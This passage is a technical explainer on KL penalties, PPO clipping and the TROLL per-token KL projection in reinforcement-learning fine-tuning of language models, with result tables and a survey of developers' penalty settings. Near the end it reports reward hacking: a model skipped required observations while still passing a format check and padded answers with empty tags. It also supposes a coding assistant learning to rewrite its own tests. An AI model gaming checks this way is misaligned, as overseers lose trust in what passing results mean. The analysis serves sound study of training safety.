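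Even an imperfect penalty can stabilise a run that trains on old samples. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an arithmetic puzzle, with long delays between generating responses and learning from them. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with β = 0.005, whether they used k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Stability is therefore a reason to keep the penalty regardless of whether the reference model behaves safely.

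### Limits on each update

Most of these algorithms also limit how far one round of updates can move the policy. If w is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy generated it, and a is its advantage (how much better than average the response was), PPO maximises the average of

min( w · a, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · a ).

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest bound. With ε = 0.2, the bounds are 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's ratio past them, but updates for other tokens can still do so because all tokens share the same parameters. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, stress that clipping puts no hard limit on the KL or on cumulative drift. In their test on a one-billion-parameter model, replacing the clip with a smoother cutoff didn't consistently reduce drift from the policy that generated the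 samples.

A limit on probability ratios is also very different from a limit on KL. A token whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.72 stays within PPO's bounds, although the KL is about 0.13 nats. Making a one-in-a-million token 50 per cent more likely exceeds the bounds but gives a KL of only about 0.0000001 nats. Clipping treats rare tokens much as a quantilizer's cap does, except that its limit is reset relative to the current policy in every round.

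Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, replace clipping with an explicit KL limit at each token. If the new distribution is within the limit of the old one, they leave it alone. Otherwise they find the distribution closest to the new one that satisfies the limit, which is proportional to

π_old^( η/(η+1) ) · π_new^( 1/(η+1) ),

where a short numerical search finds the η that meets the limit exactly. Suppose the coding assistant's old policy is (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), and an update proposes (0.40, 0.39, 0.21), which is 0.252 nats away. With a limit of 0.0073 nats, η is 4 and the projection gives about (0.65, 0.28, 0.07).

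The projection is exact for the distribution that enters the training formula, but the network's own output can still be outside the limit, so an extra term in the objective pulls it toward the projection. To save memory, Becker and colleagues keep only the most likely tokens at each position, at most 64 and usually five to ten, plus the one the policy chose. The kept tokens nearly always cover more than 99.99 per cent of the probability.

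The next table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B with five training algorithms, first on held-out problems from the training set and then on a collection of other mathematics tests.

| Algorithm | Held-out, clipping | Held-out, TROLL | Other tests, clipping | Other tests, TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3% | 67.4% | 54.9% | 54.6% |
| PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% | 50.8% | 59.1% |
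| GSPO | 0% | 70.6% | 0% | 58.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 72.8% | 52.0% | 57.8% |

The GSPO runs with clipping diverged. On programming tasks, TROLL added 7 to 18 percentage points across the Qwen3 sizes tested. It constrained about as many tokens as clipping did, so its advantage doesn't come simply from constraining more. The tests cover models of up to 14 billion parameters and measure correct answers.

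A KL limit may restrict rare harmful tokens less than clipping does. A limit of 0.0073 nats would let a one-in-a-million token become about 1,200 times as likely in a single round, whereas clipping removes the incentive to raise the token's probability further once it has risen by 20 per cent.

### What is left when β is zero

Setting β to zero removes the penalty for moving away from the reference model but leaves clipping or projection in place. Neither limits total drift. Because KL grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, 100 rounds that each move the policy 0.0001 nats in the same direction can take it about 1 nat from the start.

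Drift from the reference may level off even without a KL penalty. Lambert shows the public log of a run that applied GRPO directly to the base version of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with β = 0. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed while the KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated. He calls this curve healthy and notes that practitioners watch the KL because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

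Two things could have restrained the drift, though neither sets a limit in advance. Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions near the policy's existing answers, as the experiments on forgetting showed, and the gradient weakens once most answers earn full reward. The reference in this run was also a base model that had not been trained to decline requests, so staying close to it would not have made the policy much safer.

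### What developers report

The penalty was standard when the reward came from a model of human preferences. In recipes where a program checks the answers, it is now optional, and many developers have dropped it. The table includes recipes described by Lambert and by Liu and colleagues, and one research project that reports its own setting.

| Recipe | Penalty toward a reference | Reason or result | Reported by |
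|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO (mathematical reasoning) | None | Better performance | Liu and colleagues |
| ProRL (long reasoning runs) | k2 in the loss, with reference resets | Prevents overfitting, keeps long runs stable | Liu and colleagues |
| GLM-5 | None | Faster improvement | Lambert |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | None, and no reference policy | No reason given | Lambert |
| TMax (agents that use a command line) | None, after tests of a small penalty | The penalty made collapse less severe but lowered reward | Lambert |
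| Visual-spatial reasoning with Qwen2-VL | β = 0.0001 | Training collapsed at β = 0 | Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* |

Lambert attributes the trend to checkable rewards being much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. The controlled experiments partly support him, since a KL penalty helped far more when a model judged mathematics than when a fixed rule did. But a checker can be wrong too, and no clip or per-token limit would stop the coding assistant from gradually learning to rewrite its tests.

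For models that use tools over many steps, Lambert says the main worry has shifted from drift away from the starting model to drift away from the policy that generated the samples. Episodes can run to 20 or more turns, parts of them may come from older copies of the policy, and the generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. In TMax, instability was absent below five turns and increased past ten. Training for GLM-5 and the Kimi models ignores the gradient from tokens where the two sets of probabilities differ too much. A related method, DPPO, selects the tokens to ignore by directly estimating the divergence between the two policies. All of these methods address the reliability of the next update, which is the trust region in the optimiser's sense.

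Dropping the reference policy also saves the memory and computation needed to score every token a second time. However, developers then have no record of the run's total drift unless they save the starting model and measure the KL separately.

The visual-reasoning project shows that a stable training run may be weak evidence about reward hacking. Liao and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about objects and distances in videos. At β = 0.0001, a drift of 100 nats from the reference model lowers the objective by only 0.01 units of reward, so the penalty can't have changed the best policy much. It may still have helped when every answer to a prompt got the same score, because GRPO's reward term then vanishes and only the penalty guides the update. Liao and colleagues suggest that the need for a penalty may be specific to this kind of task.

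They also describe reward hacking. The model was asked to write down its observations before answering, but it sometimes left them out and still passed the format check. When they added a reward for length, the model padded some answers with extra empty tags.

Among these recipes, TMax and the visual-reasoning project compared training with and without a penalty, but they judged the result by reward and stability. Neither measured refusals, behaviour on unrelated prompts or the rate of rare harmful outputs. Published recipes are mostly ones that worked, so it is hard to know how many runs without a penalty failed.

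A reported β is hard to interpret without the other training details. Lambert notes that open-instruct, a public training codebase, uses a fixed β of 0.05 with the penalty in the loss, but the OLMo run used the same codebase with β set to zero. How tightly a β of 0.05 restrains a policy also depends on the estimator, the scale of the rewards and whether developers reset the reference. The companies behind the leading closed models publish little about these choices, including whether they use a KL penalty at all.
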